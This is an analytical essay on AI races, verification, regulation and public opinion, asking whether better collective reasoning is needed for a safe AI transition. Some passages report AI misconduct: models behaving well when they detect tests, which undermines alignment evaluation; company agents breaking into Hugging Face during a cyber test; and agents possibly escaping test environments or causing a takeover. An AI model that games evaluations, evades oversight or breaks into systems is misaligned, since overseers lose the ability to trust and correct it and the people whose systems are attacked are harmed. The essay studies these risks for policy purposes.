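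AI resembles the conditions in which groups failed, because nobody knows how capable an AI system must be before people lose control of it, or whether there is a single such point. But the students had little to lose. By the same calculation, cooperation would be stable even with a range of 100 to 200 chips if each player stood to lose €95 or more, and the losses from an AI catastrophe would be far greater. The leaders of a few AI companies also know one another and interact repeatedly, unlike the ten students, who were anonymous and made a single decision.

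However, careful players in the experiment could make up for a careless one by buying extra chips. Careful AI developers can't do the same if one reckless developer can cause a catastrophe alone. Even when players knew the threshold, two of the 20 groups failed, each because one member gave much less than promised.

The experiments also cast doubt on voluntary red lines. In 2009 governments agreed to keep global warming below 2°C and then pledged too little to achieve it. Barrett and Dannenberg argue that an agreed limit doesn't deter people the way a threshold enforced by nature does. A treaty that requires a pause once an AI system can copy itself would therefore need penalties as well as a clear definition. The Montreal Protocol, for example, restricted trade with countries that stayed out.

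### What rivals hide and what they can't promise

James Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) attributes war to hidden information and to promises that nobody can enforce. Both explanations also apply to AI developers who might agree to slow down.

The Russo-Japanese War of 1904 shows how hidden information can lead to fighting. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could win, while Japan's chief of staff thought the chances were even. Japan offered compromises, but Russia refused to make real concessions because it didn't believe that Japan would dare attack. The Japanese couldn't correct this belief by announcing how good their army was, because the Russians would have suspected a bluff, and they couldn't explain their plan without helping Russia defeat it.

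AI developers also have reasons to mislead one another. A company may exaggerate its progress to attract investors, which makes its competitors hurry, or hide a safety problem that would have made competitors cautious. Better forecasting and outside inspection could correct some of the resulting false beliefs.

Promises can fail even if nobody hides anything. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff to enforce it, neither can believe the other's promise of peace. Repeated dealings don't help, because a gunslinger who trusts the wrong person may be killed the first time.

 

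For example, suppose each of two states would have a 70 percent chance of winning a war if it struck first and a 30 percent chance if it struck second, and that each would lose a tenth of what is at stake by fighting. Attacking first would then be worth 60 percent of the stakes to either state, so each would need at least that much to keep the peace, and no division can give both 60 percent. Both would know all these numbers, and both would be better off with an even split that neither attacked.

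Fearon doubts that such extreme cases are common. He notes that even in July 1914, leaders who believed strongly in striking first did not reason this way. He thinks wars more often begin because a declining power fears what a rising one will do later, and the rising power can't credibly commit in advance not to do it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that this problem creates a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. A state about to gain an overwhelming advantage could promise to share the benefits, but nobody could make it keep the promise afterwards.

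AI rivals could compromise even if the winner takes everything, though some people think they can't. Rivals can share an indivisible prize by taking turns or drawing lots, if they trust each other to accept the result. Powell (2006) argues for this reason that disputes over indivisible prizes are really commitment problems.

Better knowledge can help with hidden information, but it can't make an unenforceable promise credible. How much this matters depends on which version of the two-developer game is more realistic. At the higher risk, each developer wants to pace if the other does, and Fearon thinks a small number of states could easily solve this kind of problem by talking. The experimental results support him, since 18 of the 20 groups that knew the threshold succeeded after exchanging non-binding pledges. At the lower risk, each developer would break its promise even if it were sure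 the other would keep its own.

### Leaders who warn and carry on

AI companies are a test case, because several of their leaders say publicly that the technology could be catastrophic. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

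A company that understood the danger but feared losing to a less careful rival might well adopt this policy. But at most one company can have a significant lead, so if every developer followed the policy, no more than one would ever pause, and in a close race none would.

In a July letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*, employees argued for a slower pace. Signing a letter is much easier than pausing, so the letter is better evidence of what the signers believe than of what their employers will do.

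On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they improve AI so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He says that events over the previous few months convinced him. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, these events were the attack on Hugging Face and early signs that AI was improving itself. If so, new evidence changed what an important decision-maker asked for, as people who want better epistemics would hope.

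The plan begins with independent evaluators who have nearly the same access as employees. It also calls for international cooperation and for coordination between companies, which Amodei wants exempted from antitrust law. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed to admit such evaluators and saw no need to wait for an exemption or new laws. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported a slower pace. Microsoft's Satya Nadella wanted ways to make the idea "more than just talk", but warned against letting a few companies control the technology. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, ETV Bharat reported.

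The companies immediately promised to let evaluators in, which requires little sacrifice and doesn't depend on their competitors, but they did not promise a long pause. The two-developer game would lead us to expect this from people who see the danger but don't trust their rivals. Two months later, METR's researchers estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before. The company might have moved even faster without any restraint, but its concern had not produced a slowdown visible to outsiders.

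The same behaviour would also suit a company that mainly wanted to protect its position. The investor David Sacks questioned Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. The leading company benefits if everyone slows down and keeps their place. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

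Public statements aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. If the leading company accepted a limit that hurt it more than its competitors, or let an outside body set the pace, that would be better evidence that it is willing to slow down. Support for a rule that mostly burdens smaller rivals would be evidence against that.

### Convenient beliefs and different values

Leaders may also keep racing because they have convinced themselves that they should. Suppose each developer puts the risk of catastrophe at only 5 percent if it races alone, 20 percent if its rival races alone, and 15 percent if both race. If the rival paces, racing has a payoff of 7.5 and pacing has a payoff of 5. If the rival races, the payoffs are −2.5 for racing and −10 for pacing. Each developer therefore races whatever the other does, believing that it is making the world safer.

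If the leaders of competing AI companies each believe their own company is the most careful, at least one of them must be wrong. The race between them is then partly the result of a mistake, even if it looks like a collective-action problem. Independent comparisons of the companies' safety could expose the mistake, but it may be hard to correct. Before 2008, managers who sold mortgage securities seem to have believed that house prices would keep rising, as their bonuses required, and an AI executive has far more money and status at stake. Amodei writes that not building the technology would deprive humanity of its benefits or let authoritarian powers build it instead. That may be true, but it is also a convenient belief for someone who runs an AI company.

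Motivated reasoning should be detectable in how a company's risk estimates change. If a company becomes more worried about AI in general when it falls behind, or judges its own models safer whenever a launch is due, its interests are probably influencing its estimates. If its estimates follow the evidence even when this hurts its business, the strategic explanation becomes more likely. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra supports the strategic explanation, though one decision is weak evidence about a whole industry.

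Other leaders may understand the risks and accept them. In the game with the higher risk, a developer that counts a catastrophe as a loss of 20 instead of 50 will race whatever its rival does. So two executives can agree on every probability and make opposite choices. Part of the difference is how much they value the benefits of speed. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Someone who gives great weight to the people who would die during a delay could reasonably accept more risk than someone who cares most about humanity's long-term survival.

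Better information can clarify such a disagreement, for instance by showing how many more people would die if AI were delayed by a year, but it can't settle how to weigh those deaths against a small chance of extinction.

### How much would verification solve?

People who emphasise epistemics have a good reply to much of this. The worried developer in the game races because it doesn't know what its rival believes or will do. Common knowledge of the danger would remove part of that uncertainty, and verification (reliable ways to check whether others are keeping an agreement) would remove more. Both help people find out what is true and agree on it.

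Forethought suggests that AI could monitor compliance and act as an arms inspector that doesn't leak secrets. Such an inspector could confirm what a company has achieved without revealing how, which addresses the problem Japan faced in 1904. AI negotiators could also use confidential information from both sides to find a deal that neither would have proposed openly.

At the higher risk, verification could solve most of the problem, because each developer already wants to slow down if the other does and needs only reassurance that the other is doing so. At the lower risk, each developer also needs a reason to keep its word, because knowing that a rival has slowed down makes racing more tempting unless the rival can respond.

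Suppose two developers agree to pace, and one considers racing in secret. If the other notices in time, it will race too, and the cheat's expected payoff is 0. If it doesn't notice in time, the cheat's expected payoff is 7.5. Honest pacing is worth 5, so it is the better choice if the chance of timely detection is above one third. Verification can therefore sustain an agreement without a court or a treaty, but only if the honest developer can still catch up after detecting the cheating. If a few months' lead is decisive, it can't.

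An outside authority could then offset the advantage of racing with a fine. At the lower risk, racing is worth 2.5 more than pacing, so if inspectors catch half of all cheats, a fine of more than 5 is enough. Imposing it requires political power as well as the knowledge inspectors provide. If good epistemics is defined to include that power, the claim that epistemics is sufficient becomes true by definition.

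Verification therefore closes much of the gap if the danger is great and the main obstacle is distrust. It closes less if cheating could bring a quick and permanent victory, and almost none if a developer understands the risk and accepts it. The embedded evaluators are a useful start, but a rival could rely on them only if they had the right to tell it whether a company was keeping to the agreed pace. In 2026, OpenAI limited what the investigators of the July attack could examine, and Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from METR's report. Such restricted access can inform the public, but it gives a competitor little reason to stop.

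## Could the AI transition go well without better collective reasoning?

A slowdown that every rival can verify is only one way for the AI transition to go well. The technology might turn out to be safer than people fear, or ordinary laws and habits might be enough to deal with it. If either could happen while societies reason no better than they do now, better epistemics isn't necessary for a good outcome.

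That would refute the strict claim that no good outcome is possible without better epistemics, but not the marginal claim that better epistemics improves the odds. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 70 percent with today's epistemics and 85 percent with better epistemics. The improvement would then halve the chance of a bad outcome, from 30 to 15 percent.

Most advocates hold the marginal claim. Finnveden estimates that calibrated beliefs would more than halve the risk of an AI takeover. Unless he thinks a takeover is almost certain without them, this implies that many futures avoid one anyway. Seger comes closest to the strict claim, but even a society poorly prepared for a crisis can get lucky. Refuting the strict claim therefore leaves most of the case for better epistemics intact. But the more likely the other routes are to produce a good outcome, the less improving epistemics can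 add.

### If alignment turns out to be easy

Ordinary training methods might produce AI systems that do what people intend, in which case there would be no danger of misalignment for anyone to recognise. Even researchers who are very worried don't claim to know how hard misalignment is to prevent. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues write in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024) that they don't know whether technical work can solve the problem in time.

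Alternatively, a small technical group might find a solution. Only a few companies train the most advanced systems, so the group might need to convince just a few dozen engineers and executives instead of whole populations.

But someone would still have to recognise that the solution works, and a system that only appears aligned may pass the same tests as one that is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which draws on more than 100 experts, finds that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

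For example, suppose a new alignment method has an even chance of working. Every system passes the test if the method works, but 40 percent also pass if it doesn't, because they behave well when they notice they are being tested. After a pass, the chance that the method works is only 71 percent. If only 5 percent passed when the method didn't work, that chance would be 95 percent. The group could have found the right method and still be unable to show that it works.

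Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried about deception by AI. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute calls it "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Developers can examine the inside of their own systems, and more capable AI also helps detect deception. If they are right, someone will still have to recognise a good solution, but that will be easier than it looks now.

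Solving alignment would also address only one of the main dangers. An AI system that did exactly what its owner wanted would obey even an owner who was planning a coup.

### Careful companies without public agreement

Airline passengers don't need to understand metal fatigue to fly safely. In January 1954 a Comet, the first jet airliner in service, broke up near the Italian island of Elba. The airline grounded its Comets, engineers fixed every fault they thought might be responsible, and flights resumed in March. About two weeks later, another Comet broke up. Investigators then put a whole fuselage in a water tank and pressurised it repeatedly until it split, after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. Manufacturers changed how they designed and tested aircraft, without needing the public to agree on what had caused the crashes.

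Narayanan and Kapoor think AI could follow a similar course. They point out that companies in many industries, including steamboats, mining and early aviation, once competed by neglecting safety because other people bore the cost of accidents. Regulation ended these races by shifting that cost to the companies. Among developers of self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo came out ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its unit. Narayanan and Kapoor believe safety contributed to these results, though so few companies are not enough to establish that. They also give social media as a counterexample, because its harms are hard to trace to particular products and neither markets nor regulators have dealt with them well.

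Liability works worst for the largest disasters. Kolt (2024) observes that AI developers are unlikely to bear the full social cost of the harm they cause, so they invest too little in safety. Suppose a company worth $20 billion has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can lose at most $20 billion, so its own expected loss is $200 million. On average, it would save money by refusing a $500 million safety measure that eliminated the danger.

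Standards can require the measure anyway. In aviation, as Lawfare notes, the American regulator must approve a new aeroplane before it flies, and further rules cover pilots and maintenance. But every standard depends on someone's assessment of what is dangerous. The regulator approved Boeing's 737 MAX partly on the company's assumptions about how quickly pilots would react if an automatic control system failed. After one of the aircraft crashed in 2018, the regulator estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more crashes over the fleet's lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix, and within five months a second crash brought the death toll to 346.

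The aviation example is good evidence that a technology can become safe without public agreement about its risks. But it gives little reason to think good collective reasoning is unnecessary, because investigators, engineers and regulators spend much of their time finding out what went wrong and telling one another. Much less of this happens in AI. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* warns that even the European Union's duty to report serious incidents has important limits, so companies might not have to report some cases like those of 2026.

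### Learning from mistakes

Perhaps nobody needs to foresee the dangers of AI if people can correct their mistakes as they go. In a 1959 article, "The Science of 'Muddling Through'", the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that officials can't compare every possible policy against every goal, so they consider a few small changes to what they already do, try one, and adjust it when problems appear. They can also agree on a policy without agreeing on the reasons for it. One of his examples was the expansion of old-age insurance in the United States, which liberals supported to strengthen the welfare state and conservatives supported to weaken unions' demands for private pensions.

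Aaron Wildavsky applied a similar argument to technology in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued that a society that forbids anything not yet proven safe also gives up the knowledge and wealth that would have made it safer. He usually preferred resilience (the ability to recover from harm) to anticipation (preventing harm in advance). He made an exception for dangers that people can predict and know how to prevent.

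The incidents of 2026 give this view some support. After the attack in July, Hugging Face changed its alarms so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. It could make this change without knowing how likely an AI catastrophe is.

But learning by trial and error requires errors that people survive and notice. Suppose AI causes ten serious accidents, each with a 5 percent chance of being unrecoverable. Society then has about a 60 percent chance of getting through all ten. If people learn enough from each accident to halve the danger of the next, that chance rises to about 90 percent. Even then, about half of the remaining danger comes from the first accident, before anyone has learned anything. Bengio and colleagues warn that a loss of control over autonomous AI systems could be irreversible.

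Errors can also go unnoticed. National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* points out that most rules for AI assume that a person can observe a system, evaluate it and intervene. OpenAI, for example, traced the July attack to its own agents only after the victim announced it. Gradual disempowerment would be even harder to notice, since handing each decision to AI might look like an improvement.

The political scientist Yehezkel Dror objected in 1964 that Lindblom's method works only if existing policies are mostly satisfactory and if both the problems and the means of solving them stay much the same. Those conditions may well not hold if AI compresses decades of change into a few years.

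### If AI spreads slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that change will not come that fast. *AI as Normal Technology* separates the invention of AI methods from product development and adoption, which usually take decades. Electricity barely raised productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. In August 2024, about 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. If AI spreads like electricity, courts and regulators can deal with most problems as they appear.

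Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer resilience to forecasting. They argue that probabilities of an AI catastrophe have no sound basis, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. The estimates differ by orders of magnitude, for example between superforecasters and AI experts. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather governments adopt policies that help no matter what happens, such as protecting whistleblowers, hiring technical experts and building early warning systems.

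The evidence on the speed of adoption is mixed. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, people have adopted AI faster than they adopted the personal computer, and at least 700 million use leading systems every week. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that such comparisons ignore how expensive computers were and how little most people use AI. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown*, an opinion column from November 2026, still describes adoption by mainstream businesses as slow. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about workplaces has held up reasonably well so far.

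It gives less protection against deliberate harm. Narayanan and Kapoor say in their May 2026 update for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their optimism about misuse depends on defenders gaining at least as much from AI as attackers do, and on governments investing in resilience. But they call governments' record on resilience "underwhelming". They also think freely downloadable models are only months behind the best ones, so restricting access would delay attackers only briefly. Narayanan's slides on the original essay were more reassuring, saying of preparation for catastrophic risks that "we're on track".

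In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) also says that the framework holds "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In a post that September, he wrote that he expects people to remain a bottleneck in AI research, which helps them stay in control. A fully closed loop, with no people in it, could end that, and he thinks regulating such a loop would be better than limiting computing power.

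Someone would then have to notice that the loop was closing. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, found that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its successors, and that companies don't systematically report how much of their research is done by AI. Even if slow adoption lets ordinary institutions cope, they would need good information about a few companies to know whether they could still count on adoption being slow.

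Nobody knows how likely these routes are to succeed. Suppose easy alignment, careful companies, trial and error and slow adoption each have a 15 percent chance of being enough. If those chances are independent, there is a 48 percent chance that at least one route will be enough. But rapid progress would hurt several routes at once, by leaving less time to test alignment methods, write standards and learn from accidents. If all four succeed or fail together, the overall chance is only 15 percent. If better epistemics raised each route's chance to 25 percent, the overall chance would rise to 68 percent with independent routes and to 25 percent with routes that succeed or fail together, so the marginal claim holds in both cases.

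### Acting before the evidence is in

Governments have to choose policies before they know which of these routes will work. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this the "evidence dilemma". Acting early on thin evidence can lock in rules that don't work or do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence can leave a society vulnerable.

Demands for evidence can also serve as a reason to do nothing. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes how Governor Gavin Newsom and several members of Congress opposed a California AI safety bill because it addressed harms that nobody had yet observed. Their objection had some merit, since a rule against an imaginary danger has drawbacks. But if governments applied the same standard to every danger, they could never prevent the first disaster of any kind.

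Whether to adopt a safety rule now or wait for conclusive evidence depends partly on how soon the danger might arrive. Suppose the rule costs 10 and prevents a harm of 100 if the danger is real, which a minister thinks is 20 percent likely. If a real danger has a 30 percent chance of striking before the evidence comes in, waiting has an expected cost of 7.4, so she should wait. If that chance is 60 percent, the expected cost of waiting rises to 12.8, so she should adopt the rule now.

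She may also have a third option, which is to require incident reports. Suppose the reports cost 1 and bring the evidence sooner, cutting the chance of being too late from 30 percent to 10 percent. The total expected cost then falls to 4.8. This is the best of the three options for anyone who puts the chance that the danger is real between about 6 and 47 percent. A firm sceptic would still rather wait, but would lose at most 1 by accepting the reports.

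Many proposals use this idea. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in its own right, for instance by monitoring how people use AI and how it fails. LawAI argues for "optionality", which means preparing governments for many possible futures.

Bengio and colleagues propose legal requirements that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. Until such laws exist, they want companies to make "if-then" commitments to take specific safety measures if tests find specific dangers. They would also require developers to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system's risks are acceptable. People who expect slow progress have less reason to object, because it is easier to show that a weak system is safe.

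For some disagreements, no such policy exists. Narayanan and Kapoor favour making powerful AI widely available, including as downloadable models, so that defenders can use it and no company has too much power. Someone who expects uncontrollable superintelligence would want to restrict those models. Even agreement may not produce action. In their May update, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the two camps already agreed on transparency, audits and legal protection for safety research, but that the federal government had not yet taken concrete action.

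### Do these policies replace good epistemics?

Triggered rules, which take effect when a specified condition is met, replace one demanding part of collective reasoning, because people who accept such a rule don't have to agree beforehand on how likely the danger is.

The rest of the chain from evidence to response remains, and these policies are largely ways of improving it. Incident reports help people detect problems and pass on what they have learned. A safety case is an assessment that outsiders can check. Even Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative to forecasting includes early warning systems and more expertise in government. Their disagreement with people who emphasise forecasting is about which kind of knowledge to invest in.

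A dispute at Anthropic shows how much a commitment that takes effect at a set threshold still depends on judgement. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, reports that Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". METR's report supported the idea that AI was speeding up the work, but some sceptics pointed to spending on computing power, which was growing even faster. According to *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, METR had considered training compute and was confident that its faster growth had not caused the acceleration. The word "attributable" makes the threshold depend on what caused the progress, which is much harder to establish than how fast it was. A threshold based on an agreed test score would leave less room for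 argument, though someone would have to check that the test still measured the danger.

The AI transition could probably go well without broad agreement about the future of AI. But most routes to a good outcome require somebody in a position to act to notice serious problems and judge them correctly. The clearest exception is a world in which the dangers never arise, for instance because ordinary training makes AI systems safe and nobody manages to misuse them. We may live in that world, but a government would need good evidence before relying on that.

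## Whose understanding matters more, decision-makers' or the public's?

The people who need to notice when AI becomes dangerous and judge the danger correctly could be a few hundred executives and officials, or most of the electorate. Forethought's 2026 essay on how AI could change what people believe distinguishes between raising the floor, which means improving everyone's reasoning, and raising the ceiling, which means improving "the very clearest thinking". It leaves open when a good outcome depends on the floor and when it depends on the ceiling.

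A school course on judging sources would raise the minimum level of understanding in a society, and a better forecasting tool for specialists would improve the best understanding available. Neither necessarily helps decision-makers, because the clearest thinkers often have little power. In 2005, Raghuram Rajan warned of a severe financial crisis, but the IMF, where groupthink prevailed, kept reassuring governments. Part of the task is therefore to get the best available understanding to decision-makers.

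### A few people with little time

Perhaps a few hundred people in AI companies and the American and Chinese governments decide when to train a more powerful system, when to release it and when to stop. They often decide quickly and in secret. Voters could not have objected when OpenAI restarted its cyber test on 7 July 2026, because the public learned of the test only after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July.

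In his 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden gives two reasons for starting with AI companies and governments. When AI that can transform the economy first appears, they will have the best models, and so the best chance of building good AI advisers. They will also be making the decisions he most wants people to get right. He hopes to impress them early with what AI advice can do, so that they invest in it before they need it.

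He would like some of this work to happen inside the companies, because toolmakers learn what users need by working beside them, and because outsiders may one day be unable to compete with a company's own unreleased models. He expects working with governments to be harder and tentatively suggests developing the tools elsewhere first.

Informing a few decision-makers is also much cheaper than informing the public. Spending $10,000 on advice and training for each of 300 decision-makers would cost $3 million. Spending $1 on each of America's roughly 270 million adults, which might buy each of them a leaflet, would cost 90 times as much.

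### How much do voters know?

Political scientists have long doubted that most voters could judge such decisions. In a 1964 essay, Philip Converse analysed interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Only about 2.5 percent judged parties and candidates by an abstract idea such as liberalism, and another 9 percent used such ideas loosely. Many people also changed their answers from one interview to the next, with no trend in either direction. The answers to one question, about leaving housing and electric power to private business, were consistent with a small group holding firm views and a much larger group replying more or less at random.

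A majority vote can be reliable even when most voters answer at random. If 9,800 of 10,000 voters toss a coin and the other 200 know the right answer, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time, because the coin tosses nearly cancel out.

John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) explains why the public's errors may not cancel out in practice. In his account, people pick up arguments from politicians, experts and journalists, keep those that suit their existing loyalties, and answer pollsters with whatever comes to mind first. In his Vietnam War example, the Americans who followed politics most closely supported the war most while leaders of both parties backed it. When the leaders split, attentive liberals turned against the war and attentive conservatives mostly did not. Following politics closely seems to have made people better at picking up their own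 side's view, but not necessarily better at judging the war.

If Zaller is right, a campaign to inform the public about AI would achieve little while trusted leaders told their supporters something else, but convincing those leaders would also persuade much of the public.

### Reasons to distrust the few

Leaders and their advisers may not judge much better than the public. From the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) he reported that these experts did worse than simple formulas that extended past trends. Events they had called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15 percent of the time. Specialists did no better in their own field than well-read outsiders, and experts whom the media consulted more often tended to be less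 accurate. The experts did clearly beat a group of undergraduates, so some knowledge helped, but the benefit levelled off early.

Tetlock's experts forecast things like elections, wars and economic growth, often years ahead. An engineer who predicts whether an AI agent can escape its test environment may learn the answer within days, so her judgement can improve in a way that a pundit's rarely does.

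However, the people who know most about an unreleased model usually work for the company that hopes to sell it. The company in the earlier example should release a system only if the chance of danger is below about 9 percent. Suppose the true chance is 15 percent. If the company's best expert owns shares and unconsciously halves every risk he estimates, he will arrive at 7.5 percent and recommend release. Five less skilled outsiders who guess 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 percent have a median guess of 15 percent, so as a group they would recommend delay.

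Leaders could also keep good information to themselves. Forethought describes a possible future in which companies and states with a lot of computing power easily distract the public from anything inconvenient. Their own judgement might then decline too, because their AI systems would learn from the same polluted information. Or they might maintain an excellent understanding while keeping everyone else confused indefinitely to serve their own ends. Forethought doesn't know which is more likely or more worrying. If leaders did hoard understanding, better advice for them would only strengthen their position.

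Finnveden also sees this danger. He thinks that if AI advice becomes powerful enough, it could be essential for companies, governments and opposition parties to get it at about the same time, so that they can check one another. Starting inside the companies makes this harder, unless somebody plans from the beginning how the tools will reach everyone else.

### Rule by the knowledgeable or by the many

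The philosopher Jason Brennan takes the doubts about voters furthest. In *Against Democracy* (2016), he compares an electorate to a jury. A defendant could fairly object to jurors who had ignored the evidence, because they have power over him and owe him a competent decision. Brennan argues that voters have power over everyone, but that each vote has so little effect on the result that learning about policy isn't worth the effort. He therefore wants countries to consider experimenting with epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. One version would give extra votes to people who pass a test of basic political knowledge. Another would let a council of well-informed citizens veto laws but not make them.

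Hélène Landemore defends the public's collective judgment in *Democratic Reason* (2013). She argues that groups solve hard problems better when their members think in different ways, because one person can see what another has missed, while similar experts tend to get stuck at the same point. Part of her case rests on a theorem, published by Lu Hong and Scott Page in 2004, that under certain conditions a random group of problem solvers will outperform a group of the best ones. The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the result follows almost entirely from these conditions and that little about real groups can be learned from it.

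Landemore has since proposed giving power to assemblies of randomly chosen citizens, who would hear evidence and debate before deciding. Ireland has used such assemblies as advisers. In 2017, after several weekends of hearings, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion, and the next year 66 percent of voters voted to remove the constitutional ban. An assembly improves the understanding of a small sample of the public, which is far easier than improving everyone's.

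Neither proposal fits AI very well. A test of political knowledge wouldn't pick out people who can evaluate an AI safety test, and many of those who could pass a harder exam on AI work in the industry. Landemore's diverse group can't make up for evidence it never sees, and AI companies keep much of the evidence secret.

### A theorem about majorities

Brennan and Landemore disagree partly about how likely voters are to be right. In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet calculated the chance that a majority is right. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, and each voter is right with probability p, independently of the others. With 101 voters, the majority is right if at least 51 of them are. The chance of exactly k correct votes is C(101, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(101 − k), where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of 101. Summing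 this for k from 51 to 101 gives the chance that the majority is right.

| Number of voters | If each is right 55% of the time | If each is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Majority voting in large groups magnifies whatever small advantage or disadvantage the members have. Landemore can therefore be right about questions on which people do slightly better than chance, and Brennan about those on which they do slightly worse. A large group can also match a smaller, more skilled one. Five independent experts who are each right 75 percent of the time will reach the right verdict by majority vote 90 percent of the time, and about 160 independent voters who are each right 55 percent of the time will do as well.

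Real voters share sources, however. Suppose that each of the 101 voters has a 10 percent chance of repeating one newspaper, which is right 55 percent of the time. The majority's chance of being right falls from 84 to about 74 percent. In an electorate of a million, it falls to 55 percent, the same as the newspaper's. When the newspaper is wrong, each voter has only a 49.5 percent chance (0.9 × 0.55) of being right, and with a million voters the majority is then almost certain to be wrong.

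AI could become such a source. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 10 percent of American adults had used AI, or planned to use it, to decide whom to vote for in the 2026 midterm elections. They don't all use the same model, and some will ignore its advice, so the effect is probably much smaller than in the example.

Experts share errors too. If the five experts all rely on the same flawed test, their unanimous verdict is right 75 percent of the time, no more often than a single expert's. This is a reason to seek advice from people with different training and employers, even if some are a little less skilled.

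Condorcet's result also applies only to questions with a correct answer, such as whether an AI system can copy itself. How much risk to accept in return for faster medical progress has no correct answer, so a vote on it can only show what people want.

### What Americans say about AI

The public's views on AI are easier to study than the accuracy of those views. Recent American surveys show widespread worry, though its extent depends on the wording. Reuters and Ipsos questioned 4,506 adults online in the six days up to 5 October 2026. Of the 3,526 registered voters among them, 62 percent said that AI could get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk, about the same share as in August 2025, according to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 73 percent were worried that future AI systems might threaten human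 survival, as the Egyptian news site El Balad reports in *86% of Americans support imposing independent safety standards on AI companies*.

But when ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos asked people to rate risks of AI, only 33 percent called the risk of human extinction high, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. These results are compatible, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2 percent could truthfully say that AI might endanger humanity, that this worries her, and that the risk isn't high.

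Most people also want AI to develop more slowly. Labow describes a survey of 2,140 adults in late September 2026, in which 64 percent said AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent said too slowly. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30 percent wanted to pause the development of powerful AI until someone could assess its safety, and another 47 percent wanted to slow it down for the same reason. Fourteen percent preferred the current pace and 5 percent a faster one.

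Some of these wishes may conflict. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults, most wanted to slow AI down but also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. If China doesn't slow down, America can do both only while its lead lasts. In the Quinnipiac poll, 69 percent thought it important to keep competing with China, but 81 percent said safety should take priority over staying ahead. A president could claim public support for either racing or slowing down by quoting only one of those figures.

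Regulation is popular in both parties. Among the Reuters/Ipsos voters, 80 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans supported stricter rules. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports a May poll of 1,002 registered voters, taken before the attack on Hugging Face. In that poll, 77 percent said it was "extremely" or "very" urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. Eighty percent said rules should put protecting the public first, while 19 percent chose promoting innovation.

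Other answers suggest these opinions are not very settled. In the Fox poll, 69 percent of voters under 30 called regulation urgent, compared with 84 percent of those 65 and over. Yet according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), people under 30 were more worried about the speed of AI than people over 60. Young people may have changed their minds over the summer, or they may dislike AI without expecting much from the government.

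If Zaller is right, we would expect Republicans to follow President Trump, who has called warnings about AI a hoax. The polling partly fits this, with 24 percent of Republicans seeing a high risk of extinction, compared with 40 percent of Democrats. But 54 percent of Republicans also think AI is developing too quickly, and most want stricter rules. Either they are judging for themselves, or they are taking cues from others, such as the AI executives who have been calling for a slower pace.

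### A worry that decides few votes

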